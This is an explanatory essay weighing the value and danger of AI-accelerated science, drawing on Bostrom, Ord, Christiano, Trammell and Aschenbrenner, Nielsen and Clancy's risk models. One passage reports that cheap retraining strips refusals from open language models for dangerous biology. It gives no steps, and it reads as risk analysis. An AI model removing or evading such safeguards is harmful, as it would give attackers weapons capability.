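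To check whether other research jobs were similar, Erdil and Barnett had the language model GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations into those that need only abstract reasoning, those that need skilled use of a computer, and those that need somebody physically present. GPT-4.5 judged that much of the work needed more than reasoning, but it based this on job descriptions, and nobody tested an AI on the tasks. The exercise makes it plausible that a model that can only reason could not replace a whole laboratory. It does not show how much faster the laboratory would work if AI planned the studies and technicians carried them out.

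Erdil and Barnett argue that software libraries, coding assistants and laboratory machines have already automated parts of research without dramatically accelerating it, which suggests that the remaining tasks limit the overall pace. The evidence from coding assistants was weak when they wrote, because good ones were new and few organisations had reorganised their work around them.

How much harder it is to replace most workers than to replace researchers also depends on the research field. An AI that can run a biology laboratory by itself must handle delicate objects and recover from mistakes, so it probably could do many other jobs. An AI could replace mathematicians without having the physical skills for a job like plumbing. Research also tolerates failure better than most work does, because one excellent idea can make up for a hundred bad ones, whereas a surgeon or a payroll clerk has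 to be reliable. Few rules require a human to do AI research, salaries in the field are high, and AI companies understand the work better than any other. For these reasons, AI research might be among the first jobs to be automated, even if medical research is among the last.

### What productivity figures can show so far

Erdil and Barnett predict that several disruptive waves of automation will reach ordinary workers before AI transforms science. A wave large enough to reshape the labour market should sharply raise output per hour, but that did not happen in the United States in 2025. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, labour productivity in private business outside farming grew 2.2%, down from 3.0% in 2024 and close to the average of 2.0% since 1987. Growth in total factor productivity fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. People worked 0.4% more hours than the year before, which would be unlikely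 if machines were displacing workers on a large scale. The 2025 figures are preliminary, and they would not show losses in a few occupations if gains elsewhere offset them.

These statistics also give little support to the view that research will matter more. The stock of private research grew 6.3% in 2024, compared with 3.7% a year between 2007 and 2019, so firms were putting more money into research. But the bureau calculates the contribution of research from spending and an assumed return, so its estimate would not show it if AI made each researcher twice as productive.

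Programming makes the comparison harder still, since it is both ordinary work and research. Jones and Tonetti note that language models increasingly write code that software engineers used to write. National accountants count some of firms' in-house software development as research and development. If AI takes over that work, both sides can claim their prediction came true.

New energy materials still reach the market slowly even though the search for them has become much faster, which fits part of Erdil and Barnett's account. This shows that automating part of research is not enough, but not that accountants and shop workers will be replaceable before chemists. A proper test would compare, field by field, how many hours of paid work AI has taken over in research jobs and in other jobs. Total productivity figures cannot provide that comparison.

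### Economic value and long-run value

Erdil and Barnett measure value mainly by output, and critics can reasonably object that a cure can be worth far more than its price. Jones and Summers agree that measures of income per person account poorly for illness and early death, and give this as one reason their estimates of the return to research may be too low.

The reply strengthens the case for research, but it also applies to some ordinary labour. Many people die of conditions that doctors already know how to treat. Automated nursing, transport and construction could bring them those treatments, and the price of these services would also understate their value. Research has a clearer advantage where no treatment exists.

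Ideas have another advantage over a longer period. Charles Jones points out that a million workers need a million computers, but any number of people can use the same idea at once. In his theory, living standards in the long run grow only as fast as the number of people searching for ideas. Birth rates are falling in most of the world, so that number may eventually shrink and growth may stop. AI could prevent this by searching for ideas too, whereas AI that only did existing jobs in the existing way would make people richer for a time without adding to their knowledge.

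The theory assumes that extra machines become less useful when there are too few people to work with them. But if AI and robots could do all the work, machines could build and run more machines, and output could keep growing for a long time without new ideas, until land, energy or materials ran short. This growth would also pay for more laboratories, which is why Erdil and Barnett expect science to speed up mainly through automation outside research.

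Judging research by its effect on output can also understate its importance, because research can help decide who holds power. A government that automated research into weapons, computer chips and AI might add less to national income than one that automated shops and offices, but still gain a decisive advantage over its rivals.

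## The case that arriving sooner matters less than where the future leads

In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published "Astronomical Waste", an essay about what is lost when technology develops late. He starts from the fact that stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars. If a future civilisation could support ten billion people around each of them, 10^23 people could live there at once, and every second of delay in settling it would prevent more than ten trillion possible lives. If minds could run on computers, the number would be far higher.

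Total utilitarians, who want the sum of everyone's well-being to be as large as possible, seem to have an overwhelming reason to speed up technology. Bostrom thinks they have an even stronger reason to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential. If galaxies were usable for only one billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of that time. A rise of one percentage point in the chance that civilisation never reaches them would cause the same expected loss. Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

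By the same calculation, the gain from even the boldest forecasts for AI is small. Making a century of progress in a decade would put civilisation 90 years ahead. In a future lasting a billion years, that is worth about as much as eliminating a one-in-eleven-million chance of extinction.

This argument counts people who may never be born. On a person-affecting view, Bostrom estimates that sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each living person, a disaster he compares in scale to world poverty and disease. Living people might also gain enormously from life-extending technology, but only if it arrived before they died. They would then have to weigh speed against safety, a trade-off that Bostrom modelled for advanced AI in 2026.

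The argument also depends on later dangers being small. If civilisation faces a 20% chance of destruction in every century, indefinitely, it will survive four more centuries on average. Removing all of this century's risk raises the average to five, so the benefit is one extra century, far less than a billion years. Anyone who thinks existential risk is high today therefore needs a reason to expect it to fall later before claiming that reducing it now has astronomical value.

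### Four ways to change the path

Toby Ord generalizes these comparisons in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He writes v(t) for the value of humanity's existence at time t and τ for the length of its future, so the area under the curve of v(t) is the average value per year multiplied by τ. He then defines four simple changes to the curve.

| Change | New path | Effect on total value if the end date is fixed | Effect if the end moves forward too |
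|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement by δ years | v(t + δ) | (final value − present value) × δ | −present value × δ |
| Speed-up by a factor γ | v(γt) | (final value − average value) × (1 − 1/γ) × τ | −average value × (1 − 1/γ) × τ |
| Gain of size g | v(t) + g | g × τ | timing does not change |
| Enhancement by a factor k | k × v(t) | (k − 1) × average value × τ | timing does not change |

The formulas for advancements and speed-ups are approximations that work for small changes. An advancement shifts the path earlier. A speed-up compresses it, so people achieve in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. A gain adds the same amount of value to every future year, as saving a species might. An enhancement makes every future year better by the same proportion, which could happen if people improved their values shortly before those values became permanent.

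Somebody else would usually have made a scientific discovery later, so making it sooner brings a benefit only until that later date. It is therefore usually not a gain, even though people keep the discovery once they have it. An apparent speed-up can be temporary for the same reason. Farming transformed the pace of history, but it arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably brought about an advancement. The phonetic alphabet arose only once, so it is a better candidate for a true speed-up. AI that permanently doubled the pace of research would be a speed-up only if nobody would otherwise have built such AI a few years later.

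The length of the future, τ, appears in the formula for reducing existential risk but not in the formula for an advancement. Raising the chance of surviving a near-term danger from 80% to 81% multiplies the expected value of the whole future by 81/80, or 1.0125, as an enhancement of 1.25% would. Ord estimates that in a future of a million years, an advancement of one year is worth roughly as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival. He thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve, since moving all of civilisation forward by a year might take about a year's work from everyone alive.

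All this requires that value can be added across years. Most theories of well-being allow that, but some do not, such as one that ranks futures by the average well-being of everyone who will ever live.

### Whether progress also brings the end forward

If a future lasts ten years, and the first year is worth 1, the second 2, and so on up to 10, its total value is 55. If every advance comes a year sooner and the end date stays the same, the ten years are worth 2 to 11, and the total rises to 65. If the end also comes a year sooner, only nine years remain, worth 2 to 10, and the total falls to 54 because the year worth 1 is lost and no other year replaces it.

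In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), Ord argues that the value of faster progress depends on whether it also brings forward the end of humanity. The date of that end would be fixed if humanity lasted until the sun burned out, or until an asteroid or a supervolcano destroyed it. The end would come sooner if humanity's own development caused it, for instance by using up its resources or producing a weapon that made extinction inevitable. In the second case, advancing all progress equally makes the future worse, unless the years it skips are themselves bad. Someone who thinks the suffering of farmed animals outweighs everything good in the world today might be glad to skip those years. Ord does not say which kind of end is more likely. He criticises historians and economists who argue for faster progress because they rarely consider the question, although it affects whether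 faster progress is good or bad.

One answer is to weigh the gain in one case against the loss in the other. In the example, an advancement gains 10 if the end is fixed and loses 1 if the end moves, so it is worth making if the chance of a fixed end is above one in eleven. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* argues similarly that a civilisation that destroys itself probably does so early, before it has spread beyond one planet or learned to govern itself well, so most of the value lies in futures that last until some outside event ends them. Faster progress helps in those futures, so people should pursue it despite the risk.

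This bet is weak because it relies on the kind of ending being settled in advance. The same essay concedes that speeding up may make a self-inflicted end more likely. Losing one early year matters little, but a civilisation that destroys itself halfway through loses everything after that. If Ord's estimate for a million-year future is right, raising that risk by a few chances in a million would cancel the benefit of arriving a year early. So the bet works only for progress that leaves the chance of survival almost unchanged.

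### When only one field moves ahead

An advancement, as Ord defines it, shifts science, the economy, law and social norms together, which AI would not do. Ord notes that if only some fields advance, those left behind may hold back further progress in the others.

Suppose AI brings the hypothetical battery electrolyte E-7 to market in 2045 instead of 2060, and nothing else changes. Drivers get better batteries fifteen years earlier. But engineers who want to use E-7 in passenger aircraft still need light motors, chargers at airports and approval from aviation regulators. If those were going to be ready in 2060, the aircraft still fly in 2060. From then on, history is much the same as if chemists had found E-7 without AI.

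Ord's framework can represent a lead that fades in this way. In the ten-year example, suppose the advancement lasts until the path reaches a value of 5 and then disappears. The years are then worth 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, for a total of 59. That is 4 more than the original path, whereas a lasting advancement with a fixed end gains 10. The temporary advancement also avoids the loss from a lasting advancement that brings the end forward, because its end date does not change.

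A discovery can do a great deal of good without changing the long-run path of technology. To change that path, it would have to speed up progress in other fields too. A semiconductor that improves computers and scientific instruments everywhere is more likely to do this than a battery material, but even the time it gained would shrink wherever people were waiting for something else, such as a court decision or a twenty-year medical study.

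### Whether technology would get there anyway

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives a different reason to doubt that early discoveries matter in the long run. In *On progress and prosperity* (Christiano, 2014), he accepts that technology has made life much better and may be the most important consideration for people living over the next century, or even the next five. But he doubts that faster progress matters much to the people who come after them, because economic growth can continue for only a small part of the time civilisation might last. At 2% a year, for example, output would multiply by about 10^86 in 10,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the galaxy. Progress must eventually slow almost to nothing, and everyone born after that will have most of the useful technology there will ever be, whether their ancestors developed it in one century or the next. If the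 world of 1800 had suddenly become the world of 1900, Christiano argues, the nineteenth century would have been far more pleasant, and then the same things would have happened a hundred years sooner.

If the example includes a plateau, with the first four years worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 and each later year through the tenth worth 5, the total is 40. Advancing progress by one year without changing the end date raises the total to 44. If the plateau lasts until year 100, the original total is 490, and the advancement still adds only 4. A 1% relative increase in the chance of survival would add 0.4 to the short future and 4.9 to the long one, so a longer plateau makes reducing risk more valuable compared with advancing progress.

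In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes a related idea, the technological completion conjecture: if research does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Research funding may determine which capabilities come first, but on this view the neglected ones still arrive, either by another route or because better instruments and theory eventually make them easy enough to develop with little effort.

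The conjecture is about capabilities, which makes it more plausible for materials than it first sounds. Chemists may never make E-7, because there are so many possible compounds. But many compounds might provide the capability that matters, which is storing a lot of energy safely in a light battery. If the conjecture is true, people would have reached almost all of AI's discoveries later by some route.

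The assumption that all important capabilities will eventually be developed could be false. Bostrom mentions that a technology might be physically possible but too hard for people ever to develop, or that people might be able to develop it but never do so. AI could matter more in either case, by solving problems that human researchers never could or by trying options that nobody would have funded. Nobody knows how many important capabilities fall into those two groups.

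In Ord's framework, an advancement can still have value even if civilisation eventually reaches a plateau. Suppose civilisation spreads across many stars, and each year at that size is worth a billion of today's years. If the end date is fixed, getting there one year sooner adds almost a billion present-day years of value. Bostrom's calculations about wasted starlight rest on the same reasoning. But a larger final state also raises the value of survival, which weakens the case for ranking discovery first. If the plateau lasts a million years, a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of reaching it is also worth about a billion present-day years.

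Advancements could keep up with risk reduction if value grew exponentially until the end. Each year of advancement would then improve every later year by the same percentage, as an enhancement does. Ord thinks this is unlikely over very long periods, partly because physical resources cannot grow exponentially for that long. Even if a civilisation spread through space in every direction at a constant speed, its resources would grow only as the cube of the time elapsed.

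### When early discoveries fix what comes later

The completion conjecture concerns what people will be able to do. Bostrom says that how they use those abilities may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, the laws and customs of the time, individual choices and luck. He also allows that history may have forks at which quite different technological systems could develop. If early choices at such a fork are hard to undo, which economists call path dependence, the date of a discovery could have effects long after everyone has caught up.

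Ordinary competition can entrench a design. Suppose two battery designs are equally good, and the price of each falls by 20% whenever its total production doubles, as solar panel prices have. If the first design's total production doubles ten times before the second appears, the first will cost about a ninth as much. Few people will buy the second, so its makers will never get the practice that would make it cheap. If AI changed which design chemists found first, it would therefore also change which one the world used.

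This sort of lock-in probably fades over centuries, so it seems unlikely that a discovery in 2030 would leave people in the year 5000 still using a second-rate electrolyte. A new battery could start in a niche, as solar panels did on satellites. A design that is much better than its rival can also win even if it costs more at first.

Institutions and values are stronger candidates than discoveries for changing where the future leads. Ord argues that if the values guiding humanity become fixed, improving them beforehand could affect everything that follows, and that a society with several possible stable states could settle into a different one because of an early event. Discoveries might influence institutions and values indirectly. For example, a new chip material might give one government a lasting military advantage, and that government might write the rules everyone else lives under for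 centuries. A difference of five years could matter enormously if it determined which government found the material first.

Path dependence is a reason to care about who makes a discovery and what else is in place when they do, but it gives no general reason to want discoveries sooner. The government that won the race might be better or worse than the one that would have won a slower race. In Ord's terms, the valuable part would be an enhancement, and the years saved would hardly matter.

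### Replies from the side of progress

People who discount the future can reject much of this argument. In the case where an advancement also brings the end forward, the total falls from 55 to 54. But if they discount each year's value to the present at 3% a year, the original path is worth 44.8 and the shortened one 45.2, so a small preference for having good things early is enough to reverse the result.

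Ord thinks such a preference is a bad basis for policy. Economists have sound reasons to discount money, since people who are richer in the future will gain less from an extra dollar, but those reasons do not apply to well-being itself. People may be impatient about their own pleasures, but in the experiments Ord cites they are roughly indifferent to when others receive benefits. If advancing progress looks good only after discounting, he writes in the Forethought paper, its supporters are defending a benefit to people today at the expense of people in the future, which is far from what most of them intended.

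Ord argues that natural risk is too low to give much support to another reply, that having advanced technology sooner lengthens the future by protecting people from natural disasters. Humanity has survived for about 300,000 years. If natural events had carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction per century, the odds of lasting that long would have been about 5%, so the true risk is probably lower. Getting complete protection from natural disasters fifteen years early would then reduce the chance of extinction by at most about 0.015 percentage points.

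That figure is tiny, but so is the direct value of the advancement. Ord himself estimates that, if the future lasts a million years, advancing progress by fifteen years is directly worth about as much as reducing existential risk by 0.0015 percentage points. Protection from natural disasters could therefore be worth up to ten times as much as everything else the advancement brought. The reply fails only if faster progress adds more than 0.015 percentage points of risk from people's own inventions, which is easy to imagine.

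The most developed reply concerns dangers that people have already created. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that speeding up all sectors equally tends to lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. Their argument depends on the difference between state risk, which continues for as long as a society stays at a given level of technology, and transition risk, which comes with the step to a new one. Suppose the present level carries a 0.2% chance of catastrophe each year and a later technology would remove it. The total risk is about 18% if that technology takes 100 years to arrive, and under 10% if it takes 50. Staying at the present level is the worst choice here, because the risk would keep accumulating for as long as civilisation lasted.

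They add that growth makes people more willing to pay for safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains why, using an earlier version of this model and a similar one by Charles Jones. As people get richer, they gain less from consuming more, while staying alive matters as much as ever. Annual risk may therefore rise as technology develops and then fall as richer societies spend more on reducing it, and faster growth brings the safer period closer.

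Speeding up science does not reduce transition risk. If an invention has a 10% chance of destroying civilisation whenever it appears, making it sooner leaves that chance unchanged, and rushing could raise it. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage from the paper on the case in which risk rises more than in proportion to the pace of experiments, so that doubling the pace more than doubles the danger per year. In that case, going faster than a certain speed adds risk, but the safest speed is still above zero as long as any state risk exists. In the December 2025 version, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the two economists conclude that the safest speed "may easily be high".

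This is a good argument against stopping progress, but Ord never recommended that. He says that progress may well be better than stagnation even if advancing it by a year turns out to be harmful. The argument also points to what may be the strongest reason to think AI matters in the long run. The completion conjecture applies only while research continues, and Charles Jones fears that falling birth rates could eventually leave too few people looking for ideas. If AI kept research going when it would otherwise have stopped, it would make discoveries that people never would have, and their value would grow with the length of the future. Christiano sees little sign of such a stop in the past thousand years, but the population was mostly growing during that time.

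Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model gives less support to AI-accelerated discovery in particular, because their result assumes that every sector speeds up equally and that governments spend sensibly on safety. AI would speed sectors up unevenly, and some of the technologies it brings forward could also hasten humanity's end.

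## The case that faster discovery is itself a danger

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen argues that any deep enough understanding of nature is dual use, meaning that it serves both helpful and harmful ends. His main example is quantum mechanics, which led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine and materials science, but also to nuclear weapons. He thinks nobody could have had the benefits without the weapons.

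Similarly, in biology, a researcher who learns to make a virus safe enough to carry a gene therapy usually also learns something about what would make it more harmful. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, calls this only a rule of thumb. Whether deeper knowledge does more good than harm overall depends on how the universe works and cannot be deduced from logic alone.

Nielsen applies the argument to artificial superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. People would want such a system to find out what is true, because that leads to cures. But dangerous facts are often closely related to useful ones, so a system good at finding cures would also be good at finding weapons. In a few years it might discover things that human scientists would have needed centuries to find, or would never have found.

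Researchers can also come across a danger by accident. When the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll in 1954, its designers expected a blast of 6 megatons but got 15, because a material they had assumed to be inert took part in the reaction. Some years earlier, physicists had calculated that such a bomb would not set fire to the atmosphere, and fortunately that calculation was correct.

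### Why an obedient AI would not be enough

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Nielsen thinks the danger would remain even if this worked perfectly and no AI system ever acted against its instructions, because somebody has to decide which truths are too dangerous to reveal. Armed forces, open-source developers and companies designing gene therapies would all decide differently, and some would build models with few restrictions.

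Restrictions are also easy to remove from a model that anyone can download. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that retraining an open language model to be far more helpful with dangerous biology cost only a few hundred dollars. That result does not apply directly to models that a company keeps on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and close accounts. Refusals could therefore delay misuse, but how long depends on how far open models lag behind the best closed ones.

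Nielsen thinks that work on making AI obedient can increase the danger. The training methods that made ChatGPT polite also helped make it popular, and its success drew enormous investment into building more powerful AI. He compares restricting AI models to making matches that cannot start fires. Countries instead protect themselves from fire mainly with building codes, fire-resistant materials and alarms, and by 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety.

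People could protect themselves from dangerous discoveries, as Nielsen acknowledges. They could screen orders for synthetic DNA, restrict equipment and use AI to build defences. They have coped with thousands of new technologies by fixing problems as they appeared. This works as long as problems appear slowly enough to fix and none is fatal the first time it occurs.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

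Nielsen's argument rests on an idea from Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governance changes first. He counts the death of 15% of the world's people as devastation. Because a few people in any large population will want to cause destruction, governments would need to be much better at stopping individuals before they act. They would also need to be much better at solving problems that require every country's cooperation.

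Nielsen prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is, because the answer changes over time. The great powers could not have threatened humanity's survival in 1900, but by 1960 they plausibly could, at enormous expense. He thinks advances in biology have since made much smaller groups capable of world-changing destruction.

Civilisation's survival so far is weaker evidence than it seems that future inventions will be safe. Suppose people have made a thousand major inventions, and none was the kind that destroys civilisation. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible frequency of such inventions as equally likely, gives about a 50% chance that the next thousand will include at least one. If AI produced those thousand inventions in a decade, civilisation would face that whole risk in those ten years. A more hopeful starting assumption would give a lower figure, and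 the record alone cannot show which assumption is right.

Faster discovery could also be dangerous by reducing the skill and money needed to cause harm. Small groups have not obtained nuclear weapons because the fissile material required is scarce and fairly well guarded, though some have certainly wanted them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, worked on chemical and biological weapons to bring about the apocalypse. Its attacks killed dozens of people, far fewer than its leaders hoped. Nielsen worries that AI could give such groups the competence they have lacked.

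### What tests of biological uplift have found

Biological uplift is the extra ability to do dangerous biology that a person gains from AI. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy cites a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who argued that the main obstacle to biological weapons had been the difficulty of the research, not access to materials. Much of the skill comes from practice, so a written test of an AI model's knowledge is weak evidence of whether a beginner could use the model's advice.

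In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks to test whether AI would help them. Some of them had help from AI models and the rest had only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the series, compared with five without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to more than doubling it.

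The trial used models from mid-2025, and no similar trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared. Developers' own assessments are more recent. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers who already had ample resources, but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and its finding concerned well-resourced attackers rather than the novices in the trial. Nielsen's larger fear is of dangers that nobody has discovered yet, which neither the trial nor Anthropic's assessment could measure.

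### Decisions that arrive faster than institutions can make them

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that fast discovery could be dangerous even if no single invention would destroy civilization by itself. If a century of technological progress happened in a decade, governments would have only that decade to make a century's worth of hard decisions, such as who may own new weapons, what rights digital minds should have and who may claim resources in space. Some of these decisions would be hard to reverse.

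Twenty-three years passed between the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 and the signing of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. If technology moved ten times as fast and diplomacy did not, the world would go through what used to be 230 years of technological change before signing a similar treaty.

AI could help officials draft laws, predict consequences and check that other countries are keeping their promises. But elections and court cases take time partly because people need to hear each other out and accept the result. Discovery also moves at an uneven pace, since a team might design a harmful molecule or malicious software mostly by computer, while the defence requires clinical trials, factories and new rules. Nielsen similarly says that society-wide defences can advance only as fast as institutions do. If so, speeding up all computer-based research equally would still favour attackers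 for a time.

### Clancy's estimate of what faster science costs

Clancy told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he once thought faster science was obviously good. In his report, he weighs the usual benefits of science against a "time of perils", a future period when small groups could engineer pandemics.

He introduces the calculation with a parent who can delay science by one year. Call the value of a lifetime U, and let d be the extra chance of dying in each year of the dangerous period. A year of faster science makes that period start a year earlier, so the parent's child faces one more year of danger. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, which makes the expected cost 2dU. In return, the grandchild's life is better by a proportion x because of higher income and by a proportion y because of better health. Cost and benefit are equal when:

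2dU = (x + y)U, so d = (x + y) ÷ 2

Clancy estimates that a year of science raises income by 0.25%. He measures well-being by the logarithm of income and values a year of healthy life at 2 units on that scale, so x is 0.125%. Life expectancy has been rising by about a third of a year annually, and he credits science with 56% of the rise. A year of science therefore lengthens an average life by 0.26%, which is y. The break-even value of d is therefore about 0.2% a year.

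His full model covers everyone alive now and later. It accounts for discoveries taking a long time to benefit most people, while a new weapon could threaten everyone as soon as somebody makes it. It also assumes a 2% chance each year of an upheaval, such as AI transforming the economy, after which past trends would no longer be a guide. The break-even value falls to between 0.12% and 0.15%, depending on the version of the model.

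Clancy estimates the danger using forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting near-term events).

| Added risk per year in the dangerous period | Superforecasters | Biosecurity specialists | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person dies in an engineered pandemic | 0.0021% | 0.0385% | 0.12% to 0.15% |
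| Humanity becomes extinct | 0.0002% | 0.0228% | depends on the value of the future |

Clancy compares the specialists' figure for deaths to an extra COVID-19 every two and a half years, but that figure is still less than a third of the break-even value. If engineered pandemics could kill many people but never end civilisation, faster science would be worth the risk on either forecast.

The possibility of extinction can reverse that result. Under the specialists' forecasts, slower science is better in one version of the model if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction more than a hundred times lower, so the threshold under their forecasts should be above 10,000 years. An expected future of a million years, as in Ord's example, would exceed both thresholds.

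Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but the evidence on either side is thin. Only 14 biosecurity specialists took part, and he had to make many assumptions to turn their answers into yearly risks. The forecasts also predate today's AI models.

### How faster growth could lower the total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach a more favourable conclusion because they count how long civilisation spends at each level of technology. Let A be the technology level and δ(A) the yearly danger at that level. Then:

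total risk = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA

chance of survival = e^(−total risk)

The term dA/dt is the speed of progress. Dividing the danger per year at each level by this speed gives the danger faced while passing through that level. If progress doubles in speed, civilisation spends half as long at each level and faces half the risk there. Danger may still rise sooner, which could make the acceleration look like a mistake to people living through it.

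Faster discovery lowers the chance of catastrophe only if the yearly risk eventually falls towards zero fast enough that its sum over all future years is finite. Otherwise, a catastrophe is certain sooner or later, however fast discovery proceeds.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore ask why danger should ever fall. In their second model, even if every new technology is risky, people can give up some consumption for safety:

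consumption = A × x

yearly danger = constant × A^α × x^β

Here x is the share of possible income that people consume, and they sacrifice the rest for safety. With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling the technology level doubles the danger if x stays the same. If people instead keep consumption constant and put the whole gain into safety, x halves and the danger falls to half its original level.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, people give up more for safety as they get richer. In one simulation, the annual risk of existential catastrophe is 0.1% today, rises for about 25 years, and later falls at roughly 0.4% a year. The chance of surviving indefinitely is 65%, and an immediate ten-year jump in technology raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of the numbers for clarity, so the results are illustrations, not forecasts.

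The result depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as incomes rise. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, as Clancy assumes, people in this model never spend enough on safety to survive indefinitely. They do so only if extra consumption loses value faster than that, but the faster it does, the less there is to gain from growth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that under the same condition, people should accept very little risk of extinction from AI, however much it speeds up growth.

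Governments also have to act on this growing wish for safety. Clancy notes that health has taken a rising share of research spending, and that the cost of complying with safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970, both of which fit the model. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of a 2019 draft, a commenter objected that fear of conquest can make countries pay for dangerous technology no matter how rich they are. The objection is serious because greater wealth can increase the danger in an arms race.

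### When the dangerous period ends

The disagreement comes mainly from different assumptions about what ends the danger. In Clancy's main model, faster science brings forward the start of the dangerous period but not its end, which comes only with an upheaval that science does not hasten. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the danger fades once technology or wealth reaches a certain level, and faster progress means reaching that level sooner.

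Suppose the danger would begin in 2038 and end in 2100 if nothing changed.

| Change | Begins | Ends | Years of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2038 | 2100 | 62 |
| Science arrives a year early, end date fixed | 2037 | 2100 | 63 |
| Science and the end both arrive a year early | 2037 | 2099 | 62 |
| Science doubles in speed from 2026, end date fixed | 2032 | 2100 | 68 |
| All progress doubles in speed from 2026 | 2032 | 2063 | 31 |

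Trammell and Aschenbrenner give their own example in which acceleration is disastrous. Safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, so danger equals the technology level divided by the square of the time elapsed. If technology grows with the square root of time, the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows with time to the power of 1.5, danger falls too slowly and the chance drops to zero.

Clancy's assumption makes sense for the decision he was studying, whether a philanthropist should make ordinary scientific institutions more effective. He imagined that AI companies might separately develop defences against engineered pandemics, on a schedule that academic science would not affect. The assumption fits less well when AI itself is speeding up science, because the same systems could work on vaccines and detectors. But if the end of the dangerous period depended on building factories,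 passing laws or negotiating treaties, its date would still barely change, and faster discovery would lengthen the period, much as Clancy's model implies.

The tournament gives some support to the case for racing to safety, which Clancy discusses later in his report. Both groups expected the yearly risk of engineered pandemics to fall after 2050. The specialists expected the yearly chance of one that killed more than 1% of humanity to fall from 0.35% to 0.05%. Clancy warns that these figures are too noisy to rely on heavily.

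### Developing protective technologies first

Both models mostly treat science as a single thing that people can speed up or slow down. Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) quotes Bostrom's 2014 version, which recommends delaying technologies that raise existential risk and hastening those that reduce the risks from nature or other technologies.

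*Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) describes several ways one technology can reduce the risk from another. Some technologies, such as vaccines, defend people against an existing threat. Others make a dangerous technology safer to use, as better containment does for a laboratory, or replace it, as solar power can replace coal. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may do more good than changing the speed of all research.

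The main objection is that nobody can reliably predict which discoveries will protect people. The inventors of leaded petrol and of the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer meant to help. A battery like the hypothetical E-7 could keep vaccines cold in a village clinic or keep an armed drone in the air longer. The mathematician John von Neumann wrote in 1955, in a passage Clancy quotes, that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He expected any attempt to separate useful from harmful research to fail within a decade.

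This objection is strong for basic science and weaker for finished products. Nobody in 1925 could have sorted the equations of quantum mechanics into safe and dangerous ones, but it is easy to see that better air filters for hospitals are mainly protective. Differential development also needs only a temporary separation. Clancy points out that even a delay of several years could be valuable if AI is about to transform what defenders can do.

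Nielsen also doubts that technology follows a fixed course. He argues that people will never invent most possible technologies, so the choice of what to explore matters. Even if Bostrom's completion conjecture is true, the order in which capabilities arrive is not fixed.

It is less clear who would pay for the protective work. Airlines lose money when planes crash, and deaths per passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in fifty years. Companies have much less reason to prevent harms that appear decades later or fall on strangers, as happened with asbestos. A company that uses AI to design drugs will earn money from the drugs but little from protecting the world against others' misuse of the same knowledge.

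Protective technologies can also be dual use. Monitoring helps people prevent fires, epidemics and nuclear smuggling, but it also gives power to whoever does the monitoring. A government that could detect every dangerous experiment could probably also find every dissident. Nielsen hopes cryptography might let inspectors detect a threat without seeing everything else, for instance by screening encrypted DNA orders. However, he says nobody yet knows how to build a whole surveillance system that works this way.

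## How much more thinking can speed up research when experiments stay slow

Faster discovery can do great good or great harm only if AI speeds up research by a lot. MacAskill and Moorhouse believe the amount of thinking put into research could grow ten-million-fold in a decade. The supply of furnaces, laboratory mice and patients would grow far less, and more thinking would not make a mouse age faster. The effect on research therefore depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution.

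### Why slow experiments set a ceiling

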